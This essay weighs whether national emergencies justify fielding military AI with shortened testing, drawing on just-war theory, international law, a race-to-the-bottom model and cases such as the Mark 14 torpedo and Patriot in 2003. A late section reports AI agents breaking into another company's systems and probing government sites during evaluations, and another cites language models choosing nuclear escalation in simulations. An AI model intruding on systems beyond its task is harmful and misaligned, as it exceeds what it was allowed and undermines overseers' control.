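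Others say that leaders in a supreme emergency do wrong but have an excuse. Brian Orend compares them to a man who, in mortal terror, grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that political and military committees discuss such choices at length and would send a panicking member out of the room. Officials who approve software also deliberate, so they need a justification and can't use terror as an excuse.

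### What the law already allows

Lawyers settled part of this argument before Walzer wrote. Some German jurists had held that the necessities of war override its rules, a doctrine called *Kriegsraison*. Germany's chancellor argued similarly in 1914, telling parliament that necessity knows no law and that German troops had to cross neutral Belgium.

American judges at Nuremberg rejected the doctrine in the Hostage case of 1948, in which German generals stood trial for killings and destruction in occupied Europe. The judges held that soldiers must follow the rules even if that means losing a battle or the war. The governments that wrote those rules had already taken military needs into account, so a general who pleads necessity against a flat prohibition is counting those needs a second time.

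Some rules allow for necessity in their own text. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Lothar Rendulic was tried for devastating the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944, which he had done because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They never came in the strength he feared. The judges acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to him, but they convicted him on other charges.

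The law on precautions works in a similar way. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to take all "feasible" precautions to spare civilians. Fewer precautions may be feasible under fire than in a long peace, so a state in real danger can sometimes test less without breaking this rule. But because the rule already takes the danger into account, the state can't also use the danger as a reason to ignore the rule.

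The International Court of Justice came closest to recognising an exception for survival in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons of 8 July 1996. The judges found that using such weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but said they could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with "the very survival of a State" at stake. They split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Some of the seven opponents thought every use unlawful, while others objected to the court leaving the question open.

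The court did not grant an exception for survival, though defenders of the survival argument can fairly say that it didn't rule one out. The judges held unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must be compatible with the law of armed conflict, and they didn't explain what counts as a threat to survival. The opinion is also about using a weapon and doesn't address fielding an untested one.

A state that breaks an international obligation outside the conduct of war can sometimes plead necessity under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other states concerned. These conditions resemble Walzer's, but Article 25 makes an important addition by denying the plea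 to a state that contributed to the situation. Article 25 is also a useful standard for judging exceptions to a ministry's own testing rules, although it doesn't govern them.

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a government to suspend some rights during an officially proclaimed domestic emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government may do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must notify the treaty's other parties. It may never suspend the bans on torture, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive criminal law, or the rights to life, to recognition as a person before the law, and to freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

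Privacy isn't on that list, so a government could use AI to search its citizens' messages in a real emergency if it met the conditions. It could not let a program choose citizens for arbitrary execution. In war, whether a killing is arbitrary depends largely on the law of armed conflict.

### A risk that nobody measured

A government that fields a half-tested system accepts some chance of killing civilians, even though it doesn't intend to kill them. It doesn't know how large that chance is because it skipped the test that would have measured it.

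This seems easier to excuse than bombing a city, because the government doesn't intend anyone's death and may hope that the system works perfectly. Even Bellamy, who rejects Walzer's exception entirely, lets leaders take greater risks with enemy civilians in a supreme emergency, provided they are attacking military targets.

A rule requiring safety tests also differs in kind from the ban on killing the innocent. Coady compares that ban with the ban on lying. Someone who kills an innocent person has something to regret, whatever the reason, but someone who lies to a murderer about where his victim is hiding does not. Skipping a test looks more like the lie if nobody is harmed. It's also reversible, since the state can withdraw the system or finish the tests later.

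The opposing case starts with Walzer's own view that soldiers must do more than avoid intending civilian deaths. They must make a positive effort to prevent them, at some risk to themselves. With an autonomous weapon, testing is a large part of that effort. *The supreme emergency of war (2014)* argues that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes them, every situation that justifies a war ought to count as one. On that view, the ordinary unintended deaths of war already need a very strong justification, and a government can't treat them lightly just because it didn't aim at anyone.

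Skipping a test also makes a careful wager impossible, because officials lose their best evidence about *h*, the harm that the standard prevents. Choosing to go without that evidence is worse than being unable to get it.

After the bombing study of 1941 showed British commanders how badly their crews aimed, they could no longer honestly claim to be attacking a factory and hitting the houses around it by accident. Without the study, they could have kept making that claim and believing it, though the bombs would still have killed the people in the houses.

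Both sides have a point, and which one is stronger depends on whether anything besides testing limits the harm. A drone with a small warhead that flies only over empty fields can't kill many people, however badly its software fails. The risk is unknown but limited, so an emergency may well excuse skipping the drone's tests. Nothing similar limits the harm from a program that tells commanders whether a nuclear attack is under way. Skipping that program's tests is harder to excuse than many deliberate breaches of the rules, because one error could kill more people than the emergency itself.

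### A country under invasion

Suppose an invader sends thirty attack drones at a country's cities every night, and each one that gets through kills one person on average. The defenders have an interceptor that has completed the first twenty of forty planned trials without a dangerous failure, such as attacking a civilian aircraft or crashing into a street. The other twenty would take a month.

The danger is imminent, since people are dying every night. Whether it is grave enough for Walzer depends on the invader's aims. A war over a border province wouldn't entitle the defenders to bomb the invader's cities. But the defenders only want to stop a series of trials early, and a nightly attack on homes is grave enough to justify that much smaller breach.

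The defenders should still look for alternatives, such as tested guns or jammers, and use them if they could do the same job. Suppose there aren't enough of these, and that launching one interceptor at each drone would stop half the drones and save fifteen lives a night.

Twenty trials without a dangerous failure don't prove the interceptor safe, because a true failure rate of 14% would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. If we use 14% as a cautious upper estimate and assume that each failure kills one person, thirty launches a night would kill about four people and save fifteen, so the defenders should field the interceptor now.

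With no trials at all, they couldn't say this. The interceptor does more harm than good if more than half of its launches fail dangerously, and without trials nothing rules that out. But five clean trials would already make such a high rate unlikely, and five might take only a few days. The emergency is therefore a good reason to stop at twenty and a poor reason to start at zero. (The sums assume that the trials resemble combat. If the enemy finds a signal that confuses every interceptor at once, the real rate could be far worse, so a crew needs some way of switching them all off.)

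It also matters who bears the risk. Most of the people a stray interceptor might hit are also the people it protects, which makes the choice much easier to defend than one that shifts the danger onto foreigners. The defenders may not be breaking any international rule, since they are taking the precautions feasible in the circumstances. They do need a waiver of their own testing rule, but the reason for it lasts only until the attacks stop or enough tested weapons arrive. They can run the other twenty trials in the meantime.

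### A country at peace

Suppose a country at peace has built a model that chooses targets for long-range missiles. The testers want six more months, but intelligence officers believe a rival will have something similar in three months. Ministers order the military to deploy the model at once to keep the lead.

This fails the test of imminence. The rival may be dangerous, and a future defeat might even be catastrophic, but nobody is attacking. Walzer considers a similar mistake in his account of Norway. In the winter of 1939–40, Churchill was already calling Britain's situation a supreme emergency, although its army had not yet fought a battle. In April the navy mined neutral Norwegian waters to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Germany, which had known of the plans for months, invaded Norway the next day, and Britain wasn't ready to defend the country it had put at risk.

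Walzer doesn't think a just cause lets a state reduce its own risks at the expense of innocent people. The ministers are doing much the same as Churchill, since the people hit by a wrongly aimed missile would not benefit from the lead.

They also have other options, such as paying for more test ranges, running trials in parallel, or using the model for planning exercises while people continue to choose the real targets. Article 25 would present a further problem if they had to satisfy it. If the rival sees an untested targeting system pointed at it and cuts its own testing in response, the ministers have contributed to the danger they cite as their justification.

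Their best answer is that a country that loses some races won't get a second chance. Walzer himself says that the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb faced a supreme emergency while they feared that Germany would build one first. The law can also sometimes recognize a long-term danger. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril may be "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable, though it rejected Hungary's plea of necessity.

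So the ministers would have to show that losing a three-month lead makes disaster close to certain, and that fielding an unreliable model would prevent it. They can't show either by guessing at a rival's progress. The atomic scientists had stronger grounds, because their rival was Nazi Germany and the war had already begun. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress. That ended their emergency, but the bomb programme continued.

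## Does fielding AI sooner with less testing make a state safer?

Even a real emergency excuses a shortcut only if the shortcut works, and there is a serious case that fielding AI sooner protects people. The interceptor in the invasion example would save a net of about eleven lives a night, so waiting a month for the remaining trials would mean more than three hundred additional deaths. Even a perfect system can't protect anyone if it arrives after the state has surrendered. A state that fields a decisive weapon first may also never have to use it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, traces this last idea to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who wrote that a much stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants", though Abiri thinks the idea fails for AI.

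Hegseth also argues that fielding AI early helps the military learn faster. The Department of War's January strategy directs the services to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". On this view, the best test is use in the field, because engineers on a test range can only reproduce the jamming they already know about, and the enemy keeps inventing more. A drone that crews fly from February, with a software fix every week, may well be safer by August than one that spent those six months on a range. Lopez reports that Hegseth said in his January speech that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He has a point, since delay is dangerous too. An assessment of the dangers of a faulty jammer should also include the drones that get through before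 the jammer is fielded.

A state can learn from an AI system's failures in use only if someone records them and they are small enough for the state to survive. That rules out learning this way for a program that warns of incoming missiles.

### When a shortcut pays

The survival argument's fourth premise compared *d* × *L*, the expected loss from keeping a standard, with *h*, the expected harm that the standard prevents. When the standard is a safety test, *h* has two parts: *r*, the amount by which skipping the test raises the chance of a self-inflicted failure, and *F*, the harm such a failure would do. It might be a strike on the state's own troops, a massacre of civilians or a false alarm that starts a war. Skipping the test pays only when

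*d* × *L* > *r* × *F*.

Suppose a state has a 1% chance of defeat over the next six months, and fielding a system now, instead of after six months of tests, would cut that chance by a tenth. Then *d* is 0.001, and fielding the system now reduces expected harm by 0.001 of the harm of defeat. Suppose also that skipping the tests adds a 1% chance of a serious failure, so *r* is 0.01. If the failure would be a fifth as bad as defeat, skipping the tests adds expected harm of 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002 of the harm of defeat. That is twice the reduction, so the state should test. If the failure would be only a twentieth as bad, the added harm is 0.0005, and the state should field the system now. The added harm equals the reduction when the failure is a tenth as bad as defeat, because *d* is a tenth of *r*.

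These numbers are invented, but the rule is useful without exact ones. An error in a program that plans supply convoys will rarely do a tenth of the harm of losing a war. For a missile-warning program, *F* may be as large as *L*, since a false alarm could start the war the state fears. In that case, the shortcut makes the state safer only if it lowers the chance of defeat by more than it raises the chance of failure. Officials tend to invoke survival for the systems that matter most in a war, and those are often the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

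By skipping six months of tests, the state gets the system only six months earlier, but a fault stays in the system until somebody finds it. In the case where skipping the tests made the state safer, the state gains 0.001 once and loses 0.0005 in every six months that the system runs untested. If the tested version would have protected the country equally well, the losses match the gain after a year and exceed it from then on. A minister can therefore be right to skip the tests at first, but the decision leaves the state less safe overall if nobody runs them within the year.

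The calculation also assumes that the rival's behavior won't change. If the rival responds by cutting its own tests, *d* shrinks and both sides are left with faults that more testing could have caught.

### When everyone takes the shortcut

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. The model was meant for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they suggest that it also fits other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

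Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity runs from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would from the largest possible advantage in skill.

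In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one considers lowering its *s* by a tiny amount, *ε*.

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*.
2. If it wins, it can expect *s*. If a rival wins, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Winning is therefore worth *se* more than losing, and the cut gains the team *ε* × *se*/*µ*.
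3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has now made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The cut costs it *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, the formula would give 1 or more, and the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

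When *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%.

The teams gain nothing from this danger, because they have all cut precautions by the same amount and each still wins with probability 1/*n*, as it would have if nobody had cut. With two teams, each has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety. In the break-even rule, *d* is positive for the first team that cuts its precautions and zero once the others have followed.

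More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The paper has further formulas for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
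| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take safety risks. If everyone's capability is public, a strong team also takes them when the runner-up is close behind. Lower enmity between teams helps in every case, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects. Officials who describe a rival's success as a threat to national existence increase enmity.

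These percentages are not forecasts for real states, because the model leaves out a lot. It has one finish line, whereas armies field dozens of versions of a drone over many years, and the loser of one round can win the next. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but real testing can also improve the product. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, although in a war the losing side's faulty weapons kill people too. The model also omits inspectors and treaties.

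In the model, a disaster is also equally bad for everyone. That fits an AI nobody can control, but a faulty targeting aid mostly harms its owner's troops and people near the target. A state that would bear its own failures has more reason to test than the model implies, because it suffers less if a careless rival goes first. Although its percentages suggest more, the model shows only that each side can have a sound reason to cut its precautions, given what the other is doing, and that both can end up worse off.

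### How long a lead lasts

In the race model the winner keeps the prize, but real rivals catch up. This is the first objection to racing from Abiri, a law professor at Peking University. He writes against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight could remove. He thinks this belief needs three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow development enough to matter, and that getting there first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

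His best evidence against lasting leads comes from Stanford's AI Index. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the lead fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in about a year. Costs drop quickly, researchers take their know-how to new employers, and many companies let anyone download their models.

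Newer figures support him less clearly. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the gap in this year's Stanford report at 2.7%, so it may have stopped closing, if Stanford measured it the same way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to fourteen. In that comparison, whose newest models date from December 2025, the best American score was 154.0 and the best Chinese score was 145.3. Epoch AI separately estimates that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so the gap of 8.7 points represents between seven and eight months of progress.

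A state or armed group without its own laboratories can also get close to the frontier. Since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points, as Epoch AI reports. (At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. Estimates in months depend on the method, as the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. One can count from the frontier model just above the laggard's score, from the one just below it, or from a smooth curve through all of them.)

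Abiri is right that a rival soon matches any particular model. But American companies have stayed ahead throughout, advancing while Chinese companies matched their earlier models. That is closer to a durable lead than he allows, but it isn't evidence that skipping tests produces leads. The American lead may have other causes, judging by his own figures. The United States has about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024.

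A state can also use its lead to test. A ministry that is seven months ahead can test for three months and still be four months ahead. If its lead were only four months, the narrowest gap that Epoch AI found, it would still be one month ahead after testing, though that is an uncomfortable margin.

The proponents' best answer is that these figures all compare companies' models, while armies fight with what they have fielded. If a rival's model is nearly as good, the advantage goes to whichever side fields its model first, so short leads make speed more important. Hegseth's strategy likewise calls adoption rates "decisive variables". The logic is sound, but the strategy also lists contracting, hiring and data sharing as causes of delay, and a ministry can speed up all three without dropping any tests.

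Abiri concedes that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a year of superiority gave a state decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. The dispute is then about which systems could be decisive within a year. A cheap way to stop most missiles might well make a state safer if it arrived a year sooner, but an office assistant seems unlikely to have that effect.

### Do rules cost speed, and does speed buy security?

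Abiri's evidence on his second assumption comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator set up a supervised scheme for testing new products, and firms in it were authorised 40% faster. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process to give reviewers fixed deadlines and the resources to meet them.

The drug case is useful to designers of military tests because it shows that a state can sometimes speed up a review by funding it properly. But the review still takes most of a year, and none of these examples involves an enemy. The evidence closer to AI is thin. It includes IBM's report on its own data checks and a survey of investors in digital assets, which are a different technology.

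One of Abiri's AI cases counts against his argument. To show that China regulates too, he mentions that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for a compulsory security assessment, which is almost as long as the average American lead. Later Chinese models generally got through in weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork, so the first long delay needn't be typical. Still, a company or ministry that faces a new kind of review can lose half a year to it. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and his more careful claim is that a rule's design matters more than its existence. That claim is sound, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular test is worth a month's delay.

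Abiri examines the third assumption over three periods. He expects cheap disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, then biological weapons that are easier to make, and in the long term AI systems that nobody controls. He argues that deregulation worsens each threat by removing the labels on synthetic media, the screening of DNA orders and the checks before deployment.

Much of this concerns rules for private companies, not a state's standards for its own weapons. An army can shorten the trials of an interceptor while its country keeps its rules on deepfakes. Abiri's point about rapid spread can also count against his conclusion. If a dangerous capability reaches rivals within months, strict rules in one country may only delay its arrival unless other countries adopt them too.

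The military evidence he cites is more relevant. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested language models in simulated crises and found that some chose a full nuclear attack to calm a conflict. We can't infer from a simulation how often a fielded system would do that, but the result shows a fault that a state could check for with little effort before giving such a model any part in a real crisis.

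Abiri also challenges what may be the most attractive argument for haste, that a careful country should reach very powerful AI before a careless one does. The race model offers some support for this argument. Suppose a careful team with a safety level of 0.9 is about to lose to a rival at 0.3, which would mean a 70% chance of disaster. If the careful team cuts its level to 0.5 and wins as a result, the chance falls to 50%. But if the rival responds by dropping to 0.1 and still wins, the chance rises to 90%. Abiri replies that coming first wouldn't give the careful country control, because others would steal or copy the system and strip out its safeguards. That is a better reason to guard the model closely than to be indifferent about who builds it first.

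Together, his arguments refute the belief that speed is always worth the risk. They don't rule out every shortcut, and they don't apply to a small, well-understood system that a country under attack needs this month.

### Could rivals check on each other?

If both sides cut their precautions only because they expect the other to, an agreement to stop cutting them would leave both better off. In the two-team race, it would double each team's expected payoff. But either side could then win by cheating, so neither will stop without a way to check that the other has. Treaty verification, as distinct from system verification, is meant to provide that check.

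*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, examines how states could check compliance with such agreements. One rule it considers would require developers to test how far each new frontier model could help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model widely. Inspectors would have to establish that a state's declared computing followed the rule and that the state had no undeclared computing.

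They describe six layers of checks that states could use together. Security features inside AI chips would log traces of what the chips do, devices would read the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure, for example, how much power a data centre draws. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

Inspectors could combine power sensors with other checks. For example, a state might declare that a data centre spent the spring training a particular model. Inspectors would rerun parts of that training on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They would then estimate the centre's total computing from its power use and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. If it left a third of the power use unexplained, the state would have to explain the rest.

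States could use whistleblower schemes and interviews today, because these need little new technology and states already know how to run them. It is unclear how well they would work, since a government might need only a few loyal accomplices to cheat, and some people lie well. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round the chip features and the external devices until engineers have done much more research. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, so the work looks promising, but the technology is not yet secure enough to reassure a defence minister.

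Their methods cover only computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months, which is what it takes to train a frontier model. They would not reveal whether a rival had tested the aiming software on its drones, because an army can adjust and run that kind of program with far less computing power. Treaty verification could therefore ease the race to build the most powerful models, but it would do little about shortcuts in testing ordinary weapons.

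In the race model, teams that learn each other's capabilities take greater risks, so inspectors who reported how good a rival's AI models were might make the race worse. Baker and colleagues want methods that confirm compliance while keeping models, data and code secret. Their concern is theft, but the same secrecy would help keep rivals from learning each other's capabilities. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build.

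### Pauses at the AI laboratories

Competitors sometimes slow down without a treaty. In July 2026, OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its own post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training again, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

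These companies stopped even though they are competing fiercely and have a great deal of money at stake. That counts against the claim that competition leaves no room for caution. The delay also seems modest, because two weeks is a small part of a seven-month lead.

But a state that falls behind may lose territory or lives, whereas a company loses customers. In the model, enmity is probably lower between two companies than between two hostile governments, and lower enmity makes caution easier. The laboratories also stopped after something had gone wrong, which is easier to justify to colleagues and investors than stopping because something might. They could choose when to restart, but a country under nightly attack can't pause the war while it repairs its interceptors, so it can learn little from their example. The ministers who wanted to rush out a missile-targeting model in peacetime are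 in a position much more like OpenAI's, and they have less excuse for saying that their rival gives them no choice.

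## What has happened when militaries fielded automated systems with little testing?

The break-even rule depends on figures nobody knows in advance, such as how often an untested weapon will fail. Past cases give some idea of these figures, but they aren't a fair sample. Accidents are usually investigated and shortcuts that worked usually aren't, so comparing the number of failures and successes would prove little. It's more useful to look at what each military skipped, what happened next, and how sure anyone can be that the shortcut caused it.

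### The Mark 14 torpedo

When the United States entered the Second World War, its newest submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, had a secret automatic trigger called the Mark 6 exploder. The designers wanted the torpedo to pass beneath a ship, sense the hull's magnetic field and explode a few feet below the keel, where the armour gave no protection.

Cox (2017) writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a target before the war. Each one cost about $160,000 in today's money, the budget was small, and factories couldn't make enough of them. Testers used exercise torpedoes with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and they counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship. These tests couldn't show whether a real warhead would explode. According to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, the Navy had fired two torpedoes with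 earlier magnetic exploders at an old submarine in 1926, and one failed to go off.

Submarine captains discovered the faults in combat. On 24 December 1941 the *Sargo* fired at four targets and hit nothing. The Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for the Navy's weapons, blamed the captains, and the Navy removed several from command. But the torpedo had three serious faults that hid one another:

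1. It ran about ten feet deeper than the crew had set it. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of submarines in the Southwest Pacific in June 1942, proved this by ordering crews to fire torpedoes into nets. By then the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes with very little to show for it.
2. At the right depth, many torpedoes exploded too early. In April 1943 the *Tunney* fired ten at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range. Seven would have hit, but they went off before they reached the ships. Admiral Nimitz let crews deactivate the magnetic exploders that June.
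3. With the magnetic exploders off, more torpedoes struck the hull and did nothing, because the contact trigger was faulty too. It was most likely to fail after a perfect right-angle hit. Lockwood's crews confirmed this by firing torpedoes at cliffs, and NavWeaps dates the repair to September 1943.

The evidence linking the torpedo's failures to the missing tests is about as strong as historical evidence can be. Crews reproduced the faults in trials, and the torpedo became very reliable after the repairs.

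It's harder to say how many ships escaped because of the faults. Defense Media Network reports that American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 sinkings, which a later check of Japanese records reduced to 109. That is about 13 torpedoes for every ship sunk. But some would have missed even without the faults, and Cox accepts that some of the dismissed captains were bad at their job.

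The Navy had skipped the tests in peacetime to save money, so the case is a poor guide to what a government should do with an enemy at the border. It's better evidence of the harm done by finding faults late. The contact trigger wasn't fixed until 21 months after Pearl Harbor, although test-firing a torpedo into a net or at a cliff is quick. Much of the delay occurred because officials didn't believe the captains. Weapons and Warfare adds that engineers at the Newport torpedo station had seen signs in October 1941 that the torpedoes ran too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands.

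Japan, by contrast, tested its Type 93 torpedo extensively. Its navy worked on the weapon from the early 1920s until 1935, fired live torpedoes at target ships and learned from several accidental explosions. The result was a reliable torpedo with a far longer range than any American one. A simpler trigger and more than a decade of peace also helped. The torpedo still endangered the ships that carried it. At Midway, the cruiser *Mikuma* suffered fatal damage when her own torpedoes exploded.

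The Mark 13, which American aircraft dropped, shows that tests can also get rid of a bad precaution. The Navy had told pilots to fly low and slowly when they dropped it, in the belief that a gentler fall would protect the torpedo. This made the planes easier to shoot down, and at Midway the Japanese destroyed nearly all the torpedo bombers, which scored no hits. Tests after the battle showed that the angle at which the torpedo met the water mattered more than speed or height. A low, slow drop gave a flat impact that did more damage. By 1944, with better-tested and strengthened torpedoes, pilots could drop them from 800 feet at 260 knots. (The bombers at Midway also arrived before the dive bombers that should have distracted the enemy, so the rule explains only part of their losses.)

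### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* dates the incidents to March and April 2003. Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

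The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, summarised a task force's findings that Patriot batteries worked in a "largely automatic" way and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The electronic system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and some batteries had weak links to their headquarters.

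*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a series of Army operational tests that had shown Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers never fully fixed the problem, and warnings about it didn't reach crews in training. The developers assumed that crews would catch the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. In the Tornado incident, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

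Training had made this even less likely. For twelve years, Patriot officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). So the missing test was of the software and its crew working together. A laboratory can measure how often the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, but measuring how often the crew fires also requires testing tired officers with a crowded screen.

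The record looks much worse when mistakes are counted per engagement instead of per sortie. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but two of the eleven engagements by American batteries were mistakes, or 18%. A pilot who has to fly past a battery cares about the lower figure, while an officer deciding whether to fire should care about the higher one.

The lower figure also shows why a clean test record can mislead. To be 95% confident that a battery shoots down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 flights without an incident, which no army will pay for. They can learn much more from a few dozen flights if they deliberately choose awkward cases, such as an aircraft that dives towards the radar with its identification equipment switched off.

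The task force described complicated chains of failures and often had too little data to determine exactly what went wrong. A working identification system might have saved both aircraft even with automatic firing. Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army, puts more weight on automation and training. That was his speciality, but the task force reached a similar conclusion and asked for more operator control.

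Patriot also did the job the Army sent it to do. The task force counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and the incoming missiles did no damage. American commanders feared chemical warheads, so a single missile that got through might have killed far more than three people. This is a good reason to have had Patriot in Iraq, but a weaker reason to have run it as the Army did. The Army could have kept the automatic protocol ready for a mass attack, given crews more control the rest of the time and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, which the task force later recommended.

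The Army was slow to learn from this. When it tested revised Patriot software a few years later, Hawley's team far too often saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft under conditions like those of 2003. The request to release the software mostly omitted these problems.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's small drones are probably the best case for fielding weapons first and correcting them later. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, volunteers, small companies and army workshops have built cheap attack drones from commercial parts and sent them to the front without the long trials a peacetime army would demand. Russian jamming keeps breaking the radio link between drone and pilot, so the makers keep changing frequencies. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect.

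This works because a failure usually does little damage and is easy to notice. If a workshop sends a crew ten drones with a new radio and nine lose their link before reaching the target, the pilots see their screens go blank and can tell the workshop that evening. The workshop has lost nine drones, most of which have come down in empty fields with small warheads.

It is much harder to say how much this quick cycle has helped Ukraine survive. Artillery, air defence, foreign aid and Russian mistakes have mattered too, and Russia adapts its drones quickly. The public also sees far more videos of hits than of misses. But the case for the shortcut holds whether or not drones saved the country, because it requires only that waiting for full trials would have left Ukrainian crews with fewer working drones. That is very likely when jamming changes faster than a trial can finish.

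This argument doesn't apply to a drone that attacks without any link to a person. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U can do this, but that is one side's account of its enemy's weapon. Investigators can find a camera and a powerful processor in a drone's wreckage, but they can't easily tell from it whether the software chose the target in a particular attack or a person chose it before launch.

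A drone without a link also deprives its makers of the feedback they use to improve cheap drones. It sends back no pictures, so unless another drone is watching, they may never learn whether it hit a tank or a tractor.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon's Maven project, which began in 2017, uses AI to find and identify objects in images and video. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks.

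A program that is less accurate than a human analyst can still be useful because it can process far more pictures. Suppose an analyst examines 500 objects in a shift and identifies 420 correctly. A program that processes 5,000 objects at 60% accuracy identifies 3,000 correctly but makes 2,000 mistakes, compared with the analyst's 80. Whether the program helps depends on who separates the right answers from the wrong ones and how much time they have.

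The two percentages also don't show what kinds of mistakes each side made. If the program labels a tank as a truck, the army misses a target, but if it labels a bus as a tank, the passengers could be killed.

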